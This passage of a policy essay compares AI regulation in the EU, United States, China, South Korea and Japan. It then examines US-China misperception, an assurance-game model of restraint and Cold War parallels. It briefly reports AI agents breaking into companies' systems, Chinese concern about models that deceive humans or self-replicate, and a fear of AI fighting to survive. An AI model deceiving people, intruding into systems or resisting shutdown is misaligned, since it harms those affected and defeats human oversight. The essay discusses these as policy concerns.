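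The rights story was rated partly right on competition, but it could also be rated wrong. The EU's record is mixed if every rule counts equally, because it kept its duties on general-purpose models and added two bans but postponed the duties on high-risk systems. The record looks worse when rules are weighted by how many people they affect, since the postponed duties cover job and loan applicants, who far outnumber the Europeans who will appear in the sexual deepfakes the bans target.

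Chinese regulators test chatbots on political questions before release, so a model that would fail rarely reaches the market. If refusing to accept a filing counts as pulling a model over politics, the control story predicted correctly. But the removals that Shanghai's regulator made public in 2025 concerned cloned voices, private details and pornography.

The harshest of these readings give a later score of five hits, ten partials and five misses. The most generous give seven hits, ten partials and three misses. Half of the verdicts are partial either way, and the order of the stories hardly changes.

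Bradford forecast in December 2023 that America was moving towards European-style regulation. At federal level the forecast failed within fourteen months, though she was right to warn that the next election might interrupt the trend. State laws give the forecast some support. After the election, *Navigating the AI regulatory landscape* (Perboli, Simionato and Pratali, 2025) set out the familiar three models and again described the United States as "moving towards more structured regulation". It appeared in the same month that Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws.

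### Two rules that need no theory

A story about national values should predict a government's actions better than a forecast made without one. The simplest such forecast is that the government will do this year roughly what it did last year.

That prediction was right for China in 2024, 2025 and 2026, as the CAC kept issuing targeted rules and accepting filings. For the EU, it was right in 2024, when the EU enacted the text it had agreed the previous December. It was wrong in 2025, when the Commission proposed a delay after insisting in July that there would be no pause, and right in 2026, when the EU adopted that delay. For the United States, it was right only in 2024, since Trump revoked the reporting duty in 2025 and the Commerce Department applied export controls to a model in 2026. Overall, it was right in six of the nine cases.

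The result can't be compared directly with the numbers in the table above, because guessing a direction is easier than answering five specific questions. But it does suggest that national character adds least to a forecast for China, whose policy was the steadiest of the three by this measure. An unchanging value can explain a steady policy, but a forecast of no change fits it equally well and needs fewer assumptions.

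A second rule, that policy follows the party in the White House, covers only the United States. It predicted the reversal of January 2025, but the market story did not, because the same country with the same values wrote both policies. The rule also fits Trump's first term, when the White House told agencies to avoid needless regulation, and Biden's term, which produced the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

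The party rule does not predict policy on security or on the government's own conduct. Administrations of both parties have restricted exports of AI technology, and Trump's budget office kept most of the Biden-era safeguards on agencies. A Republican administration also sent the letter to Anthropic. Republican-led legislatures such as Texas's and Democratic-led ones such as California's have passed AI laws. So the rule works only for federal duties on companies that develop AI in the United States, where it predicts policy better than the market story does.

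Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a Republican holds the White House until January 2029. Both the party rule and the market story imply that no general federal law on frontier models will pass before then, so such a law would count against both.

Assuming that a government will repeat last year's policy gives no forecast for something it has never regulated, such as chatbots in early 2023. A value story at least gives one, and the question is whether it predicts the content of the rule well.

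### Removing the country's name

One way to test the stories is to hide which government issued a provision and use the stories to guess. The four provisions below come from the laws and orders in the earlier periods.

| Provision | The stories' answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Users can easily turn off recommendations based on their personal traits | EU, for rights | China, 2022 |
| Nobody may use the tool to harm the image of the nation | China, for control | China, 2022 |
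| Employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | EU, for rights | EU, 2024 |
| A developer needs a government licence before any foreigner may use its model | China, for control | United States, 2026 |

The stories correctly identify where two of the four provisions came from. The EU has a duty similar to the first provision, but it came later than the Chinese one. Under Bradford's exception for national security, the fourth provision could be American, but it would also fit the control story, so a reader would still have to guess its origin.

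Four provisions prove little, and the result depends on which four are chosen. The stories would correctly predict four provisions on political speech, but provisions on labelling would give them no broad differences to predict. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* finds that the EU, China and various American state proposals all require disclosure when AI made the content. Any differences are in details such as the size of the lettering or who must check the metadata. *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) likewise found that, across seven jurisdictions, governments that impose the same requirement for the same purpose still write it differently enough to cause trouble for companies that must comply with several versions.

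Yang, Qiao and Li (2026) ran a similar test on a larger scale in a Chinese study, *The Complexity of U.S. Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Policy*. They collected 397 policy texts from 36 American states, sorted them by topic with software and measured how close each state came to Chinese AI regulation. Hawaii, Oklahoma and New York came closest, and California and Massachusetts also ranked high. Oklahoma votes heavily Republican and the other four vote Democratic, so closeness to China did not follow party. However, the method compares subject matter, so a state that writes a lot about deepfakes can come out close to China even if its rules on them are quite different.

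### Content, timing and strictness

The best evidence for the value stories is what each government has and has not regulated, which an observer who knew only the three stories in 2019 could have guessed. Every major Chinese regulation on AI content since 2019 has included some control over what people may say or see, even the 2023 measures that officials softened in most other respects. Congress has debated AI for years without passing a general law. The European Union has the broadest set of bans, from social scoring to face databases scraped from the internet.

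Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026), in *How national narratives drive AI policy*, argue that differences in policy come from collective stories, rooted in history, about a people's identity and the proper role of government. They think economic interests and technical disagreements alone can't explain the differences. Their argument rests on case studies of pairs of governments in tension, a method better suited to finding differences than to measuring how often governments agree.

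Counting words in official texts gives firmer support. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, took EU, American and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and built a network for each, linking terms that appeared within fifteen words of each other. To see what "safety" meant in each place, they ranked the terms most closely associated with it, using a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information. For two terms x and y it is

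log [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))] ÷ −log p(x, y)

where p(x) is the share of fifteen-word stretches that contain x, and p(x, y) the share that contain both. The value is 0 when two terms appear together as often as chance would produce, and 1 when neither appears without the other.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms closest to "safety" | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), testing (0.226) |
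| Terms with the best-connected neighbours | Conformity assessment (0.455), notified body (0.451) | Education (0.437), employment and finance (0.401 each) | Generated content (0.484), labelling (0.460) |

The texts differ roughly as the stories predict. The American texts centre on sectors of the economy, the Chinese ones on what AI generates, and the EU ones on certifying products. EU certification involves conformity assessment, the procedure by which a maker shows that a product meets EU requirements, and notified bodies, the organisations authorised to check it.

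Other results in the same study fit the value stories less well. The general term "right" was linked to more of the other terms in the American texts (0.367) than in the European ones (0.306), and privacy also ranked among the top American terms. The American texts included Biden's 2023 order, so these results may partly reflect one administration. In the Chinese texts, "rights and interests" ranked third among the terms closest to safety, behind stability and testing. Genre also affects the counts, since a statute on product approval will mention conformity assessment often whatever its drafters value. Guo and Zhang attribute the differences to institutional habits of governing and conclude that disagreement over values is not what makes coordination fail.

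A line-by-line reading of the rules is harder to reconcile with the stories. Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, tagged every provision in eleven rulebooks from seven jurisdictions, using a list of more than 70 requirements, and assigned each requirement to one of the OECD's five AI principles. China devoted over 30 per cent of its requirements to fairness, a larger share than any other jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act devoted over 40 per cent to accountability, and the American texts over 30 per cent. Safety accounted for about 20 per cent in every jurisdiction.

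A reader of the value stories would have expected Europe to lead on fairness. But the OECD principle combines fairness with human rights, so the category is wide, and the share of requirements in it does not measure how much protection people get. China's requirement to improve a delivery algorithm and an EU requirement backed by a 7 per cent fine would each count once. According to Digital Policy Alert (2024), over half of the requirements in the eleven rulebooks concern either compliance and transparency or design and testing, where national character is unlikely to show most clearly.

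In 2025, Wang and colleagues analysed 139 Chinese, European and American policies with topic modelling, which sorts documents by the words that tend to occur together, and found thirteen topics. According to the summary in *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), Chinese policies emphasised research and applications, European ones social impact, and American ones the role of government. The European result matches the story about Europe. The Chinese result is closer to Beijing's industrial plans than to control of speech, and the American one fits poorly with the story of a country that wants government to stay out of the way. But an emphasis on government could reflect Washington's rules for its own agencies, and topic counts don't show whether a text praises or restricts something.

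Two more studies show how much the result depends on which documents a researcher picks. Du's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), counted terms in texts from 2017 to 2024 and found that binding legislation made up 37.9 per cent of the regulatory approaches mentioned in Chinese documents. That supports Du's description of China as state-centred and contradicts the slogan that only Europe regulates. *How countries write their AI futures*, an LSE Business Review article by the founders of a policy database, scored the national AI strategies of 56 countries on eight themes and sorted them into four clusters, none of which matched the three models. The United States shared a cluster with Brazil, Bangladesh and Sweden, while Germany was grouped with Saudi Arabia, and China with Estonia and India. The article used the American action plan of 2025, and notes that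 the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have placed the country elsewhere. National strategies are also mostly plans for growth, so countries with very different laws can write similar ones.

Texts from one government also change over time. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) found that EU documents focused mostly on ethical AI, data and vulnerable groups before the AI Act, and on enforcement after it. Attention to the environment and the future of work faded. Risk and data protection stayed prominent, as we would expect if stable values shaped the documents.

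This gives some support to the narrower claim that values shape what rules say more than when they come or how strict they are. The clearest evidence comes from three cases in which a government weakened a rule or bill but kept its main subject. In 2023 the CAC dropped its requirement that chatbots tell the truth but kept its list of political bans. In 2026 the EU postponed its dates by more than a year but left its categories of high-risk uses almost unchanged. California rewrote its vetoed bill with far lighter duties but still aimed it at catastrophes.

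How strict a rule is sometimes has almost nothing to do with values. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, was reportedly a compromise between the Parliament and the Commission, one of which wanted 10²⁴ and the other 10²⁶. A legislature that cared a little more or less about rights could have ended up with the same threshold.

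The narrower claim fails for federal policy in the United States. Biden's officials worried that AI would discriminate against people, while Trump's worry that it will have a left-wing bias. One set of national values cannot explain both policies, which differ in their concerns as well as their strictness. Even in Europe, the rights provisions were politically contested. Chun and colleagues describe the AI Act as starting from product-safety law, with a fundamental-rights agenda added at the Parliament's request and against pressure from the Commission.

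### Events, speed, companies and rivals

Four other explanations compete with the value stories, and the record offers at least one good case for and against each.

Governments often write rules after a shock. Chun and colleagues write that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 surprised European policymakers and led the EU to add a separate track for general-purpose models to an act not designed for them. But in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, the US federal government responded with a voluntary accord. A shock helps explain why officials take up a subject but explains much less about what they will do, since ChatGPT led to content tests in Beijing, reporting duties in Washington and documentation duties in Brussels.

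How fast a rule-making body can act also matters. The CAC had binding measures on chatbots in force within nine months of ChatGPT's release, whereas the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. But an agency's speed helps only after it has decided to act. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect eight months before the CAC's rules did, although the CAC doesn't need a legislature to vote.

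The interests of domestic companies explain why France and Germany tried to remove binding duties on general-purpose models in 2023, when each had a promising developer to protect. According to the University of Turku's comparison, Chinese officials' action against counterfeit AI services also protected leading companies such as DeepSeek from being confused with imitators. But in April 2026 Chinese authorities penalised three ByteDance AI services for poor labelling, although ByteDance is one of the country's strongest technology companies. Companies' interests predict how strict a rule is better than they predict whether officials enforce it.

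A country's position in the competition is the explanation closest to the race story, but it also allows for governments that tighten their rules when they feel secure. It fits China's retreat in July 2023, when officials feared falling behind. The American record counts against it, because the United States loosened its rules and then tightened them while in much the same position. It led in January 2025, when Trump revoked the reporting duty, and still led in June 2026, when his Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by mid-2026, independent assessments put the best Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones.

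Competition can also push governments towards regulation. Mokry and Gurol (2024) analysed how China, the United States and the EU present their ambitions for governing AI. They found that all three felt a need to position themselves in a race to lead on regulation, and that concrete ideas for coordinating rules seemed to matter less to them. If that is right, a government may write a rule partly to be first, and neither the race story nor the slogan includes that motive. This explanation fits Europe best. It fits China less well, because Sheehan found that leading on AI governance came last among the goals of the officials who wrote the early rules.

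Of the four, speed best predicts timing, and companies' interests best predict strictness. None of them would have led an observer to expect a national security clause in a Chinese rule on romantic chatbots, but the control story would have.

Prabhakar and colleagues propose a way to make such comparisons depend less on which law is famous. Their framework, published in August 2026, covers China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. For each, they collect official documents up to a fixed cut-off date and score them together on set criteria, such as how well they cover serious risks and protect those affected. Each score must cite a particular provision. The framework records legal force separately from detail, because a voluntary guide can explain a practice better than a statute yet carry no penalty. The researchers chose the eight for variety,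 so the results don't show what is typical of governments in general. The scores also cover only the written provisions, not their enforcement.

The portfolio approach is especially useful for correcting the stories about America. The United States has a good deal of AI regulation in its state laws, export controls and rules for federal agencies, but someone who looks only for a general federal statute finds none and concludes that the market is in charge.

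### Public demand

Surveys give little sign that national values shape AI law directly through public opinion. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 70 per cent said AI needed regulation, and only 43 per cent thought existing laws were adequate. Such a broad majority can't explain why governments chose such different rules.

American opinion is further from the market story than federal policy is. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, majorities worried about AI companies' precautions and thought slowing development would be good, yet the government's response that month was a voluntary accord. State legislators have been closer to public opinion. A defender of the market story could reply that it describes the values of Washington's institutions, not those of the average voter, but then "American values" would be the wrong name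 for them.

People can support regulation in a poll without giving anything up, and the same people may object to a rule that makes a favourite app worse or more expensive. In China, respondents may also hesitate to criticise government policy to a stranger. Survey evidence is therefore better at ruling out the explanation that Americans do not want AI regulated than at supporting any other.

### South Korea and Japan

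South Korea and Japan are a useful check because the three-model account makes no clear prediction about either. Both are rich democracies allied with the United States, with large electronics industries and AI developers that trail the American and Chinese leaders. A theory based on values or on competitive position would predict that they regulate AI in similar ways.

The stories did not predict the record. South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, on 26 December 2024, less than two weeks after it had impeached the president. The law took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires operators of "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending to manage risks and keep people in charge. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised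 not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, the Act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and contains no penalties for private companies. They group Japan with Singapore as governments that work largely through coordination and guidance for industry, and describe South Korea as combining development policy with a comprehensive statute.

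To explain this difference by values, one would have to name a value that Koreans hold and Japanese do not, without first looking at the two laws. The strategy documents make the difference harder to explain. The LSE Business Review clusters group South Korea with France and Germany, which fits its European-looking law, but they group Japan with China, whose AI rules are among the strictest anywhere.

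The rival explanations do only a little better. Both countries trail the leaders, so their competitive position predicts the same policy for both. Companies' interests would suggest lighter rules in South Korea, where Naver and LG build large models, although the tiny fines show that industry got some of what it wanted. A shock is the more promising explanation. In August 2024 South Koreans learned that groups on the messaging service Telegram were sharing sexual deepfakes of students and teachers, and a month later the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch such material. The AI Basic Act, which includes a labelling duty, followed in December. But legislators had already been considering general AI bills for years, so the scandal may have affected the Act's timing more than its content.

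In a wider comparison, Japan's reliance on guidance looks more typical than South Korea's binding law. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined provisions relevant to general-purpose models in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions on at least three of the four subjects studied: assessing systemic risk, testing models, prohibiting uses and reporting serious incidents. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were binding, however. Definitions of general-purpose AI appeared mostly in guidance and strategy documents, and no jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

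Across these twenty jurisdictions, governments with very different political traditions covered much the same subjects and differed mostly in legal force, which goes against the idea that values mainly shape what rules say. Values may shape content mainly where political speech is involved, which would explain why China stands out so clearly. Schwab and colleagues also found that four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and that reporting duties usually ran through channels built for something else. A regulator that already supervises banks or online platforms tends to extend that supervision to the AI those companies use, so a list of a country's existing agencies may be a better starting point for predicting its AI rules than an account of its national character.

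## How misreading a rival could prevent safety cooperation

Wrong beliefs about a rival do the most harm when they lead a government to give up cooperation that would have made both countries safer. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), writing from Britain and China, saw this as a serious danger. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, they argued that misunderstanding, as opposed to fundamental disagreement, undermines trust between East Asia and the West more than people often suppose.

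Their paper is about AI ethics in general. Safety cooperation is narrower. It means joint work by rival governments to reduce the dangers of AI, such as incident warnings or shared tests. Applied to the United States and China, the argument has four premises:

1. Each government holds a simplified picture of the other.
2. The picture is wrong about safety.
3. The picture changes policy.
4. The changed policy makes cooperation less likely, although both governments would prefer to cooperate.

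The argument needs all four because a simple picture can be accurate, and two governments that understand each other well can still have good reasons to compete.

### Simplified pictures on both sides

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues point out that China's police ministry banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to meet privacy standards, though many Westerners assume that the country barely protects personal data. China's social credit system was a collection of separate schemes, many of them aimed at fraud or corrupt local officials, and most of the scores came from financial companies. Western writers described it as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. The figures that Americans commonly quoted for Chinese public spending on AI research may also have been wrong by a factor of ten.

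Chinese observers simplify too. Chinese scholars told a workshop in July 2019 that people in China tend to judge Western privacy by the United States alone, overlooking Europe's stricter rules. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). That view looks less far-fetched now that Google has a Pentagon contract for AI.

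Some of the misreading comes from translation. China's 2017 AI plan set a goal for 2030 that a common English version translates as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center". Chinese has no word for "the", and the adjective can mean "major" as well as "primary". Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* reports that Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, wrote that China wanted to be a global centre of innovation, not the only one. Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google, had told a 2017 summit that by 2030 the Chinese "will dominate the industries of AI", and that their own government had said so. As a former diplomat, Fu had reason to soften the plan, but Schmidt had still turned an ambiguous phrase into a clear threat.

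Some harsh views of a rival are accurate, however. China has used AI to track its Uyghur minority, and better translation would not make that less alarming. A Chinese official who believes that Washington wants to hold back China's AI is also right, since the Biden administration openly sought the largest possible lead. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements will remain over the relationship between the individual and the state and over the mixing of civilian and military research. Their claim about whether misunderstanding or disagreement matters more is an informed judgement based on their workshop and other scholars' work, because they did not measure the two against each other.

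### One Chinese word for safety and security

English usually separates safety, which is protection from accidents, from security, which is protection from enemies. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. It is officially translated as "safety" in the title of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that people could lose control of AI. Translators usually write "security" in the title of the 2024 requirements that regulators use to test chatbots, though the Chinese word is the same.

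Those requirements combine both meanings in one document. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a passage telling companies to be cautious with any model able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". It also quotes a list of security risks that includes content inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. An American who read only the list would conclude that AI safety in China means censorship, while someone who read only the passage on self-replication would think that the two governments worry about the same things.

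Knowing what *anquan* means does not remove the disagreement. Since 2014, Xi Jinping's doctrine of "comprehensive national security" has included the Party's hold on power in *anquan*, so a Chinese negotiator who raises political content in AI safety talks is following that doctrine. The two governments could sign a promise to cooperate on *anquan* and mean different things by it. An agreement that named a particular danger, such as models that copy themselves, would largely avoid the problem.

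ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend agreements in which each side supports the same practical rule for its own reasons. Critics have objected that such rules can have too little content to matter. The 2020 paper cites the Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty as an example, but it is a weak one because no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better test because both superpowers signed it, though the Soviet Union then violated it.

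### What experts in both countries say

Wasil and Durgin searched public statements in Chinese and English for terms such as "existential risk" and selected those by officials, senior scientists and government advisers. They found experts in both China and the United States who worried about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and about systems that escape human control. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of such an explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology and suggested that humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium.

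Fang Binxing, another of the Chinese experts, is often called the father of the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites in China. He wrote in 2020 that AI systems that came to defend a "right to survive" could fight human beings and bring disaster. His career included both censorship and this kind of AI safety, so someone's interest in one is poor evidence that they don't care about the other.

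Scientists from the two countries have also made joint statements. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings, participants including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio called for red lines. Developers would have to shut down any system that crossed one, and all its copies.

Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, not for statements that dismissed them, so they can't say how common the worry is in either country. They describe the Chinese scholars who fear for humanity's existence as an influential minority. Their evidence refutes the claim that nobody important in China takes these dangers seriously, but it doesn't show what Xi and his colleagues believe. Chinese regulation offers a little evidence about the leaders' views, because Beijing has clearly been willing to restrict its own AI companies' public services.

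### Whether China is pursuing superintelligence

Many American officials and executives believe that Beijing is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass them. China's published plans give this belief little support.

In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably could not reach it. They saw no sign of a large state project to build it. The government's main national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The five-year plan released in March 2026 includes a cautious statement that China will "explore development paths"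 for AGI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a large state AGI project would require.

In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still thought China was not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They also noted that neither country had imposed the secrecy that surrounded the first nuclear weapons.

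Their phrase about public behaviour matters, because a government with a secret programme would not put it in a five-year plan. Some evidence also points the other way. In a 2018 speech, Xi told officials to seize the high ground in core AI technologies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, and the company has planned more than $53 billion of investment, mainly in cloud computing and AI infrastructure. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese laboratory Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI, but the gap looks much weaker as evidence once Alibaba is included.

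These four publications also aren't fully independent. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2020 paper, the essay in The Wire China and the working paper behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues quote him. Transformer also interviewed China specialists from other institutions who reached much the same view, so that view doesn't rest on him alone.

China's intentions may matter less than either side in this argument assumes. Whatever the government planned, Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones in 2026. A country that wants AI mainly for its factories can still end up training very dangerous models, so Washington has a reason to talk to Beijing even if nobody in China is racing.

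### Who promotes the race story

American technology companies have done much to spread the race story, often while asking for something. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on uses such as face recognition could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing California's SB 1047 that claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission on the federal AI action plan mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every request to it, including one for looser copyright rules.

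Politicians in both parties repeat the story. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said "America has to beat China in the AI race". Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China".

Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A company's financial interest explains why it repeats a claim but doesn't make the claim false. Transformer also has a possible interest, which it discloses, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is among the organisations that the article describes as influencing Biden's policy on China.

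Showing that the story changes policy is harder. Anthropic used the rivalry to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia used it to argue for looser ones. A story that people can use to argue for opposite policies can't be the main cause of either, and companies would probably want contracts and light regulation even if China had no AI industry. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." That describes a way to win support for policies that people already wanted.

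Cooperation is different, because China is the opponent in every version of the story. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international AI regulation, conservatives attacked him for "schmoozing". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. The United States had earlier left Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes. It also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which published the Beijing AI Principles in 2019, on a list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

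The story can also weaken supporters of safety rules in China. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its action plan. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it illustrates how an American slogan could help produce the Chinese behaviour it describes.

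### When restraint pays

A simple game can show when a mistaken belief leads to a bad decision. Suppose Washington and Beijing each choose between racing and restraint, such as holding back a dangerous model until it passes agreed tests. The table lists Washington's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | Beijing restrains | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
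| **Washington races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments do best if both show restraint. A government that races while its rival holds back gains a lead but also takes on the danger of building the model, so its payoff is only 3. The worst outcome for a government is to hold back while its rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side prefers mutual restraint but will hold back only if it expects the other to do so.

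The game has two stable outcomes. If both sides show restraint, a side that starts racing lowers its own payoff from 4 to 3. If both race, a side that stops alone lowers its payoff from 2 to 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does.

Let *p* be the probability, in Washington's view, that Beijing will restrain itself. The expected value of each choice is:

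- restraint: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

If *p* is the probability that Beijing holds back, restraint is better for Washington when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be greater than two thirds. So even though both governments prefer mutual restraint, Washington does better by racing if it thinks Beijing is only slightly more likely than not to hold back.

Washington can wrongly distrust Beijing or wrongly trust it. Suppose Beijing would have restrained itself, but Washington expects it to race. Washington races and gets 3 instead of 4. Beijing, now getting 0, starts to race as well, and both end up with 2. If instead Beijing is racing and Washington wrongly trusts it, Washington gets 0 instead of 2. Needless distrust is harder to notice than misplaced trust, because Beijing responds by racing, which seems to confirm what Washington expected.

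Correcting a misreading of Beijing helps only if it moves Washington's estimate of the chance of Chinese restraint past two thirds. If the real chance is 80 per cent and Washington puts it at 50, a better understanding of China would change Washington's choice and raise its expected result from 2.8 to 3.2. But if the real chance is 50 per cent and Washington puts it at 20, racing is the better choice at either figure.

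The threshold itself depends on the payoffs. In each row below, one payoff changes for both governments and the others stay the same.

| Change to the game | Restraint pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 2/3 |
| Governments catch cheating early, so restraining against a racer is worth 1, not 0 | 1/2 |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous and worth 1, not 2 | 1/2 |
| Racing against restraint is worth 3.5, not 3 | 4/5 |
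| Racing against restraint is worth 5, not 3 | Never |

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, derived the general form of this condition for AI companies deciding how much to spend on safety. They identified five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, larger gains from mutual cooperation, smaller losses from being cheated, smaller gains from cheating, and larger losses when everyone cheats. The political scientist Robert Jervis had given much the same conditions for rival states in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978). Askell and colleagues add that if one side visibly trusts the other less, the other has reason to trust it less in return.

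Nobody has measured these payoffs, or *p*, for the United States and China, and governments make many such choices, not one. But the game suggests which kinds of cooperation misreading is most likely to block. A government that warns its rival about a dangerous incident loses little if the rival never returns the favour, so its threshold is low and even distrustful governments can take part. At the other extreme, if winning the race is worth 5, understanding the rival better will not help. Misreading matters most in between, for agreements that expose a government to a significant but bearable loss if the other side cheats.

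### Fear and aggression in the Cold War

Governments can't observe *p* directly, so they have to infer it from what a rival does. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, explains why this is difficult. In a security dilemma, both sides would settle for being safe, but each frightens the other by arming to protect itself, then takes the other's response as proof of hostility. A state that wants to expand also arms, so from outside it can look the same as one that only wants to be safe. "The same hostile actions" can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, Jervis writes, and historians often need the archives to tell which motive was at work.

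Whether a government should reassure a rival or stand firm depends on which of two models fits the conflict. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout summarises both models, which come from Jervis's 1976 book. In the spiral model, both sides exaggerate each other's hostility, so threats make the conflict worse and reassurance can ease it. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates its opponent's resolve, so concessions encourage it and firmness stops it. A government that applies the wrong model makes war more likely while trying to prevent it.

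The missile gap is the best-known example of exaggerated hostility. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimated that it could have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles within a few years. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the gap. By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it went on to deploy more than a thousand land-based missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union then passed that number around 1970.

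This resembles the sequence in the game, where needless distrust helps at first but leaves both sides worse off once the rival responds. Still, the Soviet Union had few missiles largely because its early ones were clumsy and expensive, not because Khrushchev had chosen restraint. Jervis also cites evidence that Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to pressure the West over Berlin. And the American build-up continued after officials knew the truth, so the mistake can't have been its only cause.

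The Soviet biological weapons programme is an example of misplaced trust. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its work, much of it inside Biopreparat, which was disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the scale of the programme became clear only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

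Inspections might have exposed the cheating, but better knowledge of Soviet culture would not have. The United States lost less than the zero in the game suggests, because it already considered germ weapons of little military use and could deter a biological attack with its nuclear forces. The treaty was probably worth signing even though one member cheated. Cheating on an AI agreement might do more harm if a few months of secret development could produce a lasting lead.

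Distrust also contributed to the cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that until he toured the old American sites in 1991, he had believed the Americans were still secretly making biological weapons. If he was right about what his colleagues thought, Moscow was breaking the treaty partly because it wrongly assumed that Washington was too.

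### The case that the rivals understand each other

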